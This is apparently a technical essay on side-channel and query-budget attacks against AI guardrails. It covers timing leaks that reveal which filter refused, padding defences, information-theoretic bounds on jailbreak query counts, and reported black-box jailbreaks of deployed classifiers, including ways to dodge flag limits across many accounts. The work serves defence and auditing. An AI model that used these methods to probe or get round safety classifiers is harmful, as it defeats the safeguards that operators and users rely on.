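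### Repeating a measurement

Take the earlier example of a delay that indicates the wrong decision 10% of the time. An attacker who sends the same prompt three times and goes with the majority is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Taking the majority of three readings lowers the error rate to 2.8%, and taking the majority of five lowers it to 0.9%. If the two decisions are equally likely, the majority of three raises the leakage from the 0.531 bits calculated earlier to 0.816 bits. Because tripling the readings less than doubles the leakage, repetition is an inefficient way to gather bits, though it works well for determining a single fact reliably.

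Detecting a small difference in response time takes far more readings than detecting a large one, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings. If two exits are 50 ms apart and delays have a standard deviation of 200 ms, the attacker needs about 288 readings of each exit before the gap is three times its standard error. If the exits are ten seconds apart, one reading of each is enough.

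Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured the effect of repeated readings on a different timing leak, which shows whether a service has recently processed the same text. Their classifier's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.807 with ten readings per candidate to 0.962 with twenty.

Repeating a prompt gives a more accurate reading only if the noise in each reading is independent. If three requests wait in the same queue, one burst of traffic can distort all three readings. An operator can deliberately make readings share the same noise by computing an extra delay from the prompt and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same delay. If that delay causes a wrong reading, repeating the prompt never corrects it.

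The attacker can still reword the prompt slightly to get a new delay, as long as the rewording doesn't change the decision. An attacker studying the architecture can also average over different prompts instead of repeating one. A fixed delay therefore protects the verdict on one exact prompt better than it protects the system's design, and the same is true of randomised decisions.

Villa and colleagues suggest a related defence: storing refused prompts for a limited time and refusing any repeats immediately. Only the first response time then depends on which filter made the decision. This would hinder attacks that need many identical requests, but not one that can detect a ten-second gap from a single request.

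### Padding, release times and batching

Adding a random delay to each refusal is a weak defence. Villa and colleagues note that late filters still have a higher minimum delay than early ones, so an attacker can repeat each request and compare the fastest responses.

Padding delays quick responses so that their timing resembles that of slower ones. Villa and colleagues propose that the system pick a delay at random from the response times of successful requests and hold each refusal until that delay has passed. They showed that standard statistical curves fit DALL·E's successful response times, but they couldn't try the defence on OpenAI's servers. Padding can't disguise every refusal, because a late one may already have taken longer than the delay drawn for it. It would also make honest users wait much longer to learn that a request had failed. A DALL·E 3 refusal that now takes 2 seconds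 might take 12, and someone trying to correct a false refusal would wait that long after each failed attempt.

With fixed release times, the service sends responses only at set intervals after the request arrives. If the interval is 5 seconds, the input block and the model's refusal in the earlier example both arrive at 5 seconds, while the output block and the full answer arrive at 15. The caller can no longer distinguish the two quick refusals, but can still tell that the output block came late. Every response also takes about 4 to 5 seconds longer. As with score levels, using fewer release times lowers the maximum leakage. A single release time leaks nothing if every response is ready by then, but every caller has to wait as long as the slowest request.

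Batching holds several responses and releases them together, which hides the order in which they finished. Faster responses have to wait for the slowest, and a batch of one request provides no protection.

### Mirage

Yan and Zhang measured the overhead of padding as a defense against a leak in the cache that many AI services share between users. When two prompts begin with the same text, the service can reuse its earlier computation and produce the first token sooner. An attacker can guess how another user's prompt continues and treat a fast response as a sign that the guess was right.

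On a small model, a response that used the cache took 44 ms to begin. Padding every sensitive request so that it looked uncached raised this to 476 ms. Mirage avoids most of that delay by padding only after suspicious behaviour. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. The first continuation gets a normal response, and a different one soon afterwards starts the padding. An honest first request still took 44 ms. On a larger model, the times were 417 ms with full padding and 150 ms with Mirage.

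The saving depends on telling users apart. In a stress test with one count shared by all users, many honest users asked different questions after the same opening, and Mirage padded 93% of their requests. Keeping a separate count for each user removed this padding in a simulation.

Mirage delays suspicious responses to about the 97th percentile of recent uncached response times. Imitating the whole range of uncached delays instead lowered the average delay from 35 ms to 10 ms, but a classifier then detected cached responses with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for Mirage. Mirage also delays every token in a reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst.

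Yan and Zhang estimate that at most 0.06 bits per query still leak. They derived this figure from one classifier's performance, so a better classifier could detect more leakage. On the largest model they tested, a classifier that used the time gaps between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63 despite the defence.

Delaying responses should also work for guardrails. The service can hold a finished response without keeping the model busy, and can adjust the target time as server load changes. If the service streams its replies, it has to delay an input block only until the first token of a normal reply would have appeared, which may take a few hundred milliseconds. Without streaming, it has to delay the block for as long as a full answer takes, which could be ten seconds or more.

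Mirage does not pad the response to a first request, which would work less well for a guardrail than for a cache. One guess at a long private text is unlikely to be right, so a single unpadded response from a cache reveals little, but one unpadded refusal may be enough to show which stage of a guardrail sent it. The trigger for padding would also have to change, since attacks on a guardrail need not share an opening, and an honest user who rewords a falsely refused request can look much like an attacker. Padding also hides less in a guardrail. Cached and uncached responses can contain the same text, so hiding the delay is enough to protect the secret, but a caller who gets a refusal can still read the refusal.

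### Callers and eavesdroppers

So far the attacker has been the caller, who knows the prompt and wants to learn about the guardrail. The attacker can also be an eavesdropper on someone else's encrypted traffic, who can't read the prompt or the reply and tries to infer them from the size and timing of the data.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* includes the abstract of Whisper Leak, a study that identified the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models. Random padding, grouping tokens and adding extra packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. Disguising the size of the data hides nothing from a caller, who sees the decrypted text.

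Another customer renting hardware in the same server can also make timing measurements. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) inferred how long a model on another graphics processor spent writing each reply, without sending the model any requests. They used these times to identify refusals with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on refusals and on answers) of up to 0.955. The attack fails when refusals aren't reliably shorter than answers, and they found no usable signal in a production system whose memory traffic came in bursts.

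This attack depends on the short refusals that mislead a caller looking for a guardrail. It puts the user at risk because an outsider can learn that the model refused the user's request, whether or not the refusal was justified.

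## Turning leakage into a minimum number of queries

An operator who knows how much each response leaks can try to work out how many queries an attacker needs, then cap each user below that number. One method is to divide the information the attacker lacks by the most that one response can supply. This works if the attacker wants to learn a fixed fact, such as a cut-off, provided the fact has many possible values. The operator has to count something else if the attacker wants to find a harmful input that gets through.

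### Learning a fixed fact

Suppose a guardrail has ten hidden rules, and the operator tossed a fair coin to switch each one on or off. There are K = 1,024 equally likely settings, so the attacker starts with log₂ K = 10 bits of uncertainty. The attacker sends N queries, then guesses the setting, accepting a probability ε of being wrong.

Fano's inequality limits how uncertain this attacker can still be at the end. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by splitting the remaining uncertainty in two. Whether the attacker's answer is right is a yes-or-no question, worth at most 1 bit. If the answer is wrong, which happens with probability ε, finding the right setting among the others takes at most another log₂ K bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K bits, and the responses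 must have supplied the rest. If I is the most that one query can leak, then

N × I ≥ log₂ K − (1 + ε log₂ K)

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

With ε = 0.01 and a guardrail that returns only "blocked" or "allowed", I is at most 1 bit and N is at least 8.9, so the attacker needs at least nine queries. If no response can leak more than 0.1 bits, the minimum rises to 89. These figures are slightly low because the formula uses a full bit for the uncertainty about whether the attacker's answer is right. For an answer that is right 99% of the time, that uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, which raises the first minimum from 8.9 to 9.8, or ten queries. Ten queries are also enough if the attacker can test each rule separately.

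The bound also covers adaptive attackers, because the information in a transcript is the sum of what each response adds to the ones before it. But the attacker's beliefs change with each response, so a query that leaks little at the start can leak much more later. Suppose one of sixteen requests makes a guardrail print a random 40-bit code, and a seventeenth request reveals which of the sixteen it is. The attacker wants both the code and the request that prints it, a total of 44 bits. At the start, the seventeenth request leaks 4 bits and each of the others leaks 2.8 bits on average. Taking I = 4 gives a minimum of eleven queries, but the attacker needs only two, because the second one leaks 40 bits.

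The quantity I must therefore be the largest leak over all queries and over everything the attacker might come to believe. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) defines it this way. In the example, I is about 40 bits, and the bound correctly gives two queries. The problem doesn't arise for a bare block, because a two-valued response can't leak more than 1 bit whatever the attacker believes.

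### A formula without K

Kaneko and Baldwin, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, make a more general claim. They say that an attacker needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, whether the secret has two values, K values or a continuous range. The number of possible secrets doesn't appear in the formula. Other researchers have begun to rely on it, and *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from language models, uses it as a theoretical basis.

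A secret with two equally likely values, such as whether a guardrail is strict or lenient, is enough to test the claim. If the response always equals the secret, I is 1 bit and a single query reveals the secret with no chance of error. Yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries (6.6 rounded up) at ε = 0.01 and ten at ε = 0.001.

The formula still fails when the readings are noisy. The delay that indicates the wrong decision 10% of the time leaks 0.531 bits per reading, so the formula gives 12.5 readings at ε = 0.01. But if the errors are independent, the majority of five readings, as before, is wrong only 0.9% of the time. A sequential test, in which the attacker keeps reading until one answer leads the other by three, takes 3.7 readings on average and is wrong 0.14% of the time.

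The next table extends the comparison to other error rates. In every row, the sequential test uses the smallest lead that keeps its error at or below 1%.

| Wrong responses | Leakage per response, I (bits) | Minimum by the formula | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 35.2 | 9.9 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | 23,000 | 5,600 |

This error is dangerous for an operator because it understates the risk. A cap of ten repeated queries would look safe by the formula, but it would allow the attacker twice the five readings needed.

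### The faulty step

Kaneko and Baldwin start their proof correctly. By Fano's inequality, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is at least the starting uncertainty minus N × I. They then observe that if the attacker is wrong with probability at most ε, the remaining uncertainty is below log₂(1/ε). Putting the two together gives

N × I > starting uncertainty − log₂(1/ε)

The paper instead concludes that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). This treats an upper limit on what the attacker still doesn't know as a lower limit on what the attacker has learned. For the two-valued secret at ε = 0.01, the correct inequality gives only that N × I is more than −5.6, which is true of every attack. The published formula requires the attacker to learn at least 6.6 bits about the secret, which is impossible because the secret contains only 1 bit.

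Their theorem also defines I as the largest leak over queries but not over beliefs, so it would need a second correction before it applied to cases like the 40-bit code.

Fano's inequality does give a valid bound for a two-valued secret, though not in the simplified form above. As Scarlett and Cevher point out, that form is negative when K = 2 and so means nothing. Keeping the exact uncertainty of the yes-or-no question gives

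N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, as before. For the noisy delay this is 0.92/0.531 = 1.7, so at least two readings. That is true, but no attacker can be 99% sure after two readings that are each wrong 10% of the time. Mutual information is a poor guide to how many times someone has to repeat a test of a single bit.

### Evidence about a single bit

An attacker can't learn more than 1 bit about a two-valued secret, however many readings they take, so each new reading adds less mutual information than the one before. But the evidence for the right answer, measured by the odds, keeps growing at a steady rate on average.

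Each reading of the noisy delay multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the answer it indicates. In logarithms to base 2, that is a step of 3.17 bits. The step goes towards the truth nine times in ten and away from it one time in ten, so the average gain is 0.8 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits per reading. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the responses look under the two values of the secret:

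D = sum over responses y of p(y | true value) × log₂ [p(y | true value) / p(y | other value)]

To be 99% sure, the attacker needs odds of 99 to 1, or 6.63 bits. Dividing by 2.54 bits per reading gives 2.6 readings. The actual test takes 3.7 on average because leads come in whole numbers. A lead of two gives odds of only 81 to 1, so the attacker needs a lead of three, which gives 729 to 1.

So for a repeated test of one bit, log₂(1/ε) should be divided by D. Kaneko and Baldwin do use D in the other half of their argument, where they describe a sequential test to show that an attacker can reach their minimum number of queries. But they treat D and I as nearly the same quantity. They write in the main text that the two differ by a factor between 1 and 2, and in the appendix they define mutual information by the formula for D. For the noisy delay, D is 2.54 bits, but mutual information with a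 1-bit secret can't exceed 1 bit. D is 4.8 times I in that case, and the ratio has no upper limit, because as the error rate falls towards zero, I approaches 1 bit while D grows indefinitely.

An attacker facing many possible secrets and noisy responses has to do two jobs, narrowing the possibilities down to a favourite and then checking it. Naghshvar and Javidi prove a lower bound on the average number of queries with a term for each. For large K and small ε, its main terms are

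log₂ K / I + log₂(1/ε) / D

with I and D each taken at their largest. They assume that no single response can rule out a possibility completely, and they subtract some corrections that matter when K is small.

Finding a hidden cut-off from unreliable answers is a well-studied problem called noisy binary search. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a bound for it in which the checking term is doubled, because the attacker has to confirm that the cut-off is above one level and below the next. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, answers that are wrong 10% of the time and ε = 0.01, narrowing down takes about 18.6 queries and checking about 5.2, or roughly 24 in total. Fano's bound gives 16.8, which is reasonably close. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives 12.5, the same as for a secret with two values. That is about half the true requirement, but the formula rises faster than the requirement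 as ε shrinks, so it becomes too high when ε is small enough.

Attackers can come close to the narrowing-down term. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes a search whose number of queries approaches log₂ K divided by the channel's capacity as K grows. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) finds the same two-part structure in other tasks, such as finding the largest of K items by noisy comparisons. In those tasks, the narrowing-down term stays the same for any allowed error below 49%, so an attacker who accepts frequent errors saves queries only on checking.

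### Where the formula survives

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the correct Fano bound for K possible secrets, and they say when their formula follows from it. The condition is that

(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 ≥ log₂(1/ε)

At ε = 0.01 this requires at least 211 possible secrets, and at ε = 0.001 just over 2,000. In their summary, they omit this condition and state the result for every kind of secret.

When the condition holds, the formula is true but can be very weak. Suppose the secret is a hidden instruction containing 500 bits and each response leaks at most 1 bit. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives a minimum of seven queries, while Fano's bound gives 494. An operator has no reason to prefer the formula here, since Fano's bound needs only one more input, the number of possible secrets.

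For a continuous secret, such as a cut-off between 0 and 1, the formula roughly holds if the attacker wants more precision as well as more confidence, so that the allowed distance from the truth shrinks along with ε. Kaneko and Baldwin's derivation keeps that distance fixed, so the information the attacker needs levels off as ε shrinks, and the claimed growth disappears.

Two of the three kinds of attack the paper tests, recovering a hidden system prompt and recovering text that a model was supposed to forget, involve secrets with enormous numbers of possible values. The third is jailbreaking, where the paper defines the secret as a yes-or-no flag for whether the attack succeeded. The theorem's condition fails for that flag, so the theorem doesn't cover the attack that matters most to a guardrail. The flag is also a strange choice of secret, because an attacker needs to find a prompt that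 works and can usually tell from the model's reply whether one has.

### Finding an input that passes

Looking for such a prompt differs from learning a fixed fact because many prompts might work, and the attacker can find one by chance without understanding the guardrail's rules. An attacker can also learn a lot about the rules and still not find a prompt that works.

The number of possible transcripts gives a bound for this kind of search. Let β be the chance that a blind attempt succeeds, meaning the chance for the best single input an attacker could choose before seeing any responses. The attacker then sends some queries, sees one of M possible transcripts and makes a final attempt. Whatever method they use, it assigns one final input to each transcript, so there are at most M inputs they could end up sending. (If the method involves random choices, the argument applies to each outcome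 of those choices.) The attacker can succeed only if at least one of those M inputs would work. Each works with probability at most β, so the chance that any of them does is at most the sum:

Chance of success ≤ M × β

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves this result for a different problem. In place of an attacker, it considers an honest analyst who looks at a dataset many times and may end up choosing an analysis for which the data happen to be misleading.

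If the guardrail returns only a flag, N queries have at most 2ᴺ possible transcripts. If β is one in a million, an even chance of success requires 2ᴺ to be at least 500,000, so the attacker needs at least 19 queries before the final attempt. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for cases with several acceptable answers, which in effect replaces log₂ K with log₂(1/β). It gives a minimum of only nine queries here, so counting transcripts is the better method when the attacker needs only a modest chance of success.

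Noise raises the minimum number of queries slightly. If each flag is wrong 10% of the time, one response can multiply the chance of success by at most 1.8, as in the earlier delay example, and the minimum becomes 23. Prior knowledge of the guardrail lowers the minimum, because an attacker who has studied a downloaded copy starts with a larger β before sending any queries.

The minimum of 19 queries is less alarming than it sounds for an interface that returns only blocks, because an attacker could get near it only if each flag halved the remaining possibilities. The attacker would have to find test prompts with verdicts that they can't predict and that reveal which harmful input gets through. The bound doesn't guarantee that such prompts exist.

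An attacker who sends only candidate attacks and stops at the first one that passes sees nothing but blocks until then. Because those earlier responses are always the same, any method the attacker uses reduces to a fixed list of inputs. The chance that any of the first N inputs on the list works is at most N × β, so a 50% chance of success takes at least 500,000 queries. Reaching that minimum requires that no two inputs on the list would work against the same possible guardrail. If the attempts succeed independently, the number is about 693,000.

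Both attackers use the same interface and get one flag per query, so the difference between 19 and 500,000 comes entirely from how predictable the flags are. Even a few unpredictable flags can help an attacker. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 queries and correctly predicts all but at most two of the flags. Anyone who knows the attacker's method can reconstruct the transcript from the positions of the wrong predictions. There are 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 possible sets of positions, so the positions can carry about as much information as 19 evenly balanced flags. At β of one in a million, the bound then allows an even chance of success.

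Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used the same kind of counting to design a leaderboard for machine learning contests. Teams in these contests repeatedly submit predictions and see a score on hidden test data, so they can end up tuning their entries to quirks of that data. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With scores from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.1, the history of 1,000 submissions contains at most about 183 bits by Blum and Hardt's count, compared with up to 3,459 bits if every score were reported to one decimal place.

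Mutual information cannot replace the logarithm of M in the transcript bound, even though auditors often have an estimate of it. Smith gave the reason when he compared his two programs. Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely inputs works, and a faulty error message prints it one time in twenty. The message leaks about 1 bit on average, the same as a balanced flag. But it gives the attacker a 5% chance of success, whereas one flag can raise the chance only from one in a million to two in a million. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about their own bound and use a worst-case measure of information instead.

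### Equal leakage, different budgets

These results all give minimums. Two systems with equal leakage per query can still require substantially different numbers of queries in practice, and Hwang and Seok (2026) give an example in *What Response Marginals Miss*.

It concerns backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor is a flaw that someone plants during training to make the classifier give a chosen label when a certain pattern is added to an image. An inspector who suspects a backdoor tries to find any pattern that sets it off. The inspector is a defender, but is searching for an input that works, as an attacker does against a guardrail.

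In the version with 24 candidates, the inspector faces one of 24 known classifiers but doesn't know which. There are 24 patterns, and exactly one works on each classifier. A query adds a pattern to a fixed image and returns one of five labels, one of which means the pattern worked. Hwang and Seok built two families of such classifiers, called FAST and SLOW. For any given query, each label is as common in one family as in the other, so the first query leaks the same amount whichever family the inspector faces. The most informative first query leaks 2.05 bits.

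The families differ in which classifiers share a label. Sixteen of the 24 classifiers cause the difficulty, and in both families the useful queries split those sixteen into two groups of eight. In FAST, each new query splits the earlier groups in half, so the number of possible classifiers falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. In SLOW, the groups from different queries mostly overlap. The first query leaves 8, the second can leave 6, and each later query may rule out only one more. Even with the best strategy, the inspector needs four queries in FAST and seven in SLOW to be sure of finding a working pattern.

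| Candidates | FAST | SLOW | Binary feedback, either family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

With H candidates, the FAST budget grows roughly in proportion to log H and the SLOW budget roughly in proportion to H. At about 1.6 million candidates, FAST takes 20 queries and SLOW takes 524,287. No formula that uses only the leakage of single queries at the start could be right for both, even to within a constant factor. The lower bounds still hold, but they are weak. Each response is one of five labels and carries at most 2.32 bits, while identifying one of 24 classifiers takes 4.58 bits, so the bounds only show that the inspector needs at least two queries in either family.

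In the last column, the response reveals only whether the pattern worked. Each failure then rules out a single classifier, so both families need 23 queries at 24 candidates. An attacker who sees only blocks until the first pass is in the same situation. FAST was quick because the inspector got labels when a pattern failed, and binary feedback removes those labels.

For any fixed chance of failure, the FAST budget still grows with log H and the SLOW budget with H, so the gap remains. The result also doesn't depend on identifying the classifier exactly. In a variant where every classifier has two working patterns, some of them shared, the budgets at 24 candidates are 3 for FAST, 4 for SLOW and 11 with binary feedback.

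Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers to behave like both families at 12, 24 and 48 candidates. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the design, so the budgets in the table apply exactly to those networks. This shows that neural networks can have such response patterns, but not that the patterns arise unless someone trains for them. The inspector also knows the full list of possible classifiers and how each would respond, which no one attacking a commercial guardrail knows.

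For a guardrail, the closest equivalent to the extra labels would be a refusal that names a category or a stage. Two such interfaces could score the same in an audit of single queries even if an attacker can combine answers much faster from one than from the other. To tell them apart, the auditor has to measure how much information the second and later responses add to the first.

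## How the bounds compare with measured attacks

A lower bound rules out attacks that use fewer queries, but real attacks may need far more. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) notes that Fano's inequality therefore can't be used to predict how well an attack will perform. Kaneko and Baldwin ran attacks to test whether the number of queries needed still varies with the leakage.

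### An inverse relation

The attacks targeted seven language models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Each attack tried to recover a hidden system prompt, get harmful text, or recover an article that the researchers had made the model forget. The attacker saw the answer text alone, or with token probabilities, a reasoning trace, or both. Each attack ended when it succeeded or reached 2,000 queries. Recovering a prompt or article counted as a success if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 for overlap with the original. A jailbreak counted if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the model's reply as harmful.

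Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage per query on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for non-adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks needed roughly a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the reasoning trace.

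The researchers conclude that leakage can be used to set query limits. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, describes leakage as a budget. If a service leaks I bits per query and allows N queries an hour, an attacker gains at most N × I bits an hour. This bound holds for information about a fixed secret if I is the largest possible leak per query. But a limit on bits doesn't directly limit the chance of finding a harmful input that passes the safeguard.

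NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

### What the leakage estimates measured

For the jailbreak task, the secret was whether the attack had succeeded, which Kaneko and Baldwin determined by running a classifier on the model's reply. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, the reply fully determines that verdict, so adding token probabilities or a reasoning trace can't increase the mutual information. Yet they estimate that these signals add about 0.5 bits per query.

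The increase must have another source. The richer signals may have made it easier for the network that estimated the leakage to infer the label. Or attacks that used those signals may have succeeded more often, which would change the entropy of the label.

In the second case, the inverse relation would be partly circular. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the success label has an entropy of 0.011 bits and the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts. If one in 30 succeeds, the entropy is 0.211 bits and the attacker needs about 30. On Kaneko and Baldwin's plot, these two points would give a slope of about −1.2, even if the attacker had learned nothing about the model. Their slopes are closer to −1, so this effect may not fully explain them, but a steep slope alone doesn't show that leaked information made the attacks faster.

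For the other two tasks, the secret in the theory is the hidden text, but the experiment again used the success label, which carries at most 1 bit even when a reply reveals an entire system prompt.

The plots include a reference line for the minimum number of queries, and no adaptive attack fell below it. The line comes from the flawed formula, so it isn't a true minimum for a yes-or-no secret. Even a correct minimum wouldn't predict a slope of −1, because attacks could take any number of queries above it. The slope also isn't enough to set a query limit, because it would still be −1 if every leakage estimate were half the true value.

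The contrast with non-adaptive attacks results partly from the design. The non-adaptive attacker ignores token probabilities, so it needs the same number of queries whether or not the interface shows them. If the estimated leakage rises while the number of queries stays the same, the slope moves towards zero.

Some of the reported statistics are also hard to interpret. For each model, the results table gives the smallest p-value from the three tasks. A value near 1 means that the measured slope was almost exactly −1 relative to its margin of error. The smallest OLMo 2 model has a value of 0.978, so all three of its p-values must be at least that high. If the true slope were −1 and the tasks were independent, this would happen about once in 100,000 experiments. Most likely, the table's caption describes these numbers incorrectly. The caption also describes each model's slope as an average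 over three tasks, but the methods section lists GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaking.

None of the attacks faced a separate guardrail. The moderation classifier judged the replies but didn't block any. If it had screened the output, it would have blocked every reply that the experiment counted as a successful jailbreak. MBZUAI acknowledges that delays, caching and additional guardrails can increase or reduce leakage in ways the experiment didn't capture. It also warns that a service with a weak moderation classifier isn't protected just because attacks on it are difficult in theory.

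The follow-up paper *Spore* doesn't test the relation independently, because it uses Kaneko and Baldwin's formula to convert its attack's success into bits. Any attack that succeeds quickly will seem to have leaked a lot by this method. *Spore* extracted private information from language models in about 5 queries on average, and chose 1.5 bits per query as a reference value for leakage. It also found that making the model's output less random had no clear effect on the number of queries, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin found that it slowed attacks. Both findings could be right, since the two studies used different attacks, but an operator shouldn't rely on less random output as a defence.

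### Binary feedback against deployed classifiers

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the classifier had flagged each query. In November 2025, AISI tested the attack on the classifiers that Anthropic had deployed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on the input classifier that OpenAI had deployed for GPT-5.

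| Target | Queries | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 |

Both attacks worked on harmful questions that the researchers hadn't used to develop them. The costs exclude months of research. AISI's summary of the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with help. The attack targeted only the classifiers, and the researchers used an existing technique to get past the models' own refusals. Most importantly, they used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans.

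Both attacks would have counted as failures under Kaneko and Baldwin's limit of 2,000 queries. Their figure of about a thousand queries with answer text alone is for models defended only by their own training, so we can infer little from it about a service with a strong classifier.

AISI's result does not contradict the lower bounds, because only an attack that used fewer queries than a bound allows could do so. If each query leaks 1 bit and the chance of error is 1%, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives a minimum of seven queries. It would give AISI's figure of 660,000 only if each query leaked about 0.00001 bits. Leakage could be that low if the attacker could predict nearly every verdict, but Davies and colleagues did not measure it.

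The result shows that an attacker with enough queries can succeed without scores, but not that hiding scores is useless. According to AISI, most earlier automated attacks needed richer feedback than a flag, so hiding scores blocked those attacks. AISI had no version of these classifiers that returned scores, so nobody knows whether an attack with scores would have taken 600,000 queries or 6,000.

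Davies and colleagues also attacked a much simpler classifier, which they made by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small general-purpose model. This attack took 25,000 to 30,000 queries. All three classifiers gave binary feedback, so they had the same limit of 1 bit per query, but attacking the strong classifiers took more than twenty times as many queries. The attacks' goals weren't identical, because the weaker classifier defended against a different set of harmful questions. Even so, the 1-bit limit can't predict the number of queries by itself.

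### Counting flags

A price of a twentieth of a cent per query won't deter an attacker. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their attack triggered many flags and that many real services would have banned the accounts. They don't report the number of flags in the main text, although it may matter more than the number of queries.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a measure of cost that includes both:

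Cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Suppose half of the 660,000 queries had been flagged, the service banned an account after 100 flags, and each new account cost $10. The attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts costing $33,000, a hundred times the price of the queries. These assumptions are invented, but they show how strongly the cost of an attack can depend on enforcement.

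A limit on flags also burdens most honest users less than a limit on queries does. Anthropic's final classifier flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so a typical user would send about 200,000 requests before reaching 100 flags. Someone who works on vaccines or computer security might reach the limit much sooner.

Attackers can adapt to a limit on flags. Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half of the queries in existing attacks on image classifiers were flagged. They redesigned the attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, although some versions needed far more queries in total. In the most extreme case, flagged queries fell by a factor of at most 1.8 while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 or more. That would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

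The entropy of a verdict explains why an attacker can collect the same information with fewer flags by sending more queries. A query with a 50% chance of being flagged leaks at most 1 bit, so the attacker gets up to 2 bits per flag. A query with a 1% chance leaks at most 0.081 bits, but the attacker gets up to 8.1 bits per flag. Collecting 1,000 bits takes at least 1,000 queries and about 500 flags in the first case, and at least about 12,400 queries and 124 flags in the second. The number of bits per flag has no upper limit, because the attacker can keep lowering the chance of a flag. An operator who limits flags therefore also needs to limit total queries.

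Researchers disagree about how to weigh flagged queries against unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that counting only flags leaves out a real expense, because some attacks designed to avoid flags send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender. That is true if the flags come from one account, but an attacker who spreads them over hundreds of accounts may go unnoticed unless the operator can link the accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can weight them by the costs on their own service.

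### Testing whether leakage predicts an attack

Testing whether leakage predicts the number of queries requires keeping the guardrail the same and changing only what it returns. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) came close to this with detectors of AI-generated images. The attacker trained a copy of each detector on its responses, then used the copy to alter images so that the detector would misjudge their origin. The table shows the results for two detectors. For 95% of test images, the copy's score differed from the detector's by no more than the error shown, on a scale from 0 to 1.

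| What the detector returned | Copy's error | Success, simpler detector | Success, more complex detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| One score | 0.31–0.33 | 91% | 93% |
| Yes or no | about 0.70 | 100% | 100% |
| Most likely source | 1.0 | 75% | 100% |
| Yes, no or "no verdict" | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The copy's error did not predict how often these attacks succeeded. They succeeded more often with yes-or-no answers than with one score, although the copy's error was about twice as large. The last two interfaces in the table had the same copy error but very different success rates. Capacity did not predict success either. Adding "no verdict" raises the limit from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, but the attacks stopped working when it was added.

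The "no verdict" option also made the detector accept fewer images, so the last interface changed the decision rule as well as the response. Yao measured success rates rather than the number of queries to a first success, and did not predict any results in advance. The comparison is a reason not to rank interfaces by a single leakage-like figure, but it isn't a direct test of leakage in bits.

A test would also have to control for the strength of the guardrail, because a very weak one would make every interface look equally bad. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), an automated search tried to change models' decisions about 40 tickets, with up to 100 queries for each. Against a simple trained classifier, it succeeded on 32.5% of tickets when the classifier returned probabilities and 17.5% when it didn't. Against a language model following instructions, the success rate under two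 of the defences tested was already 98% to 100% without probabilities, so adding them could make almost no difference.

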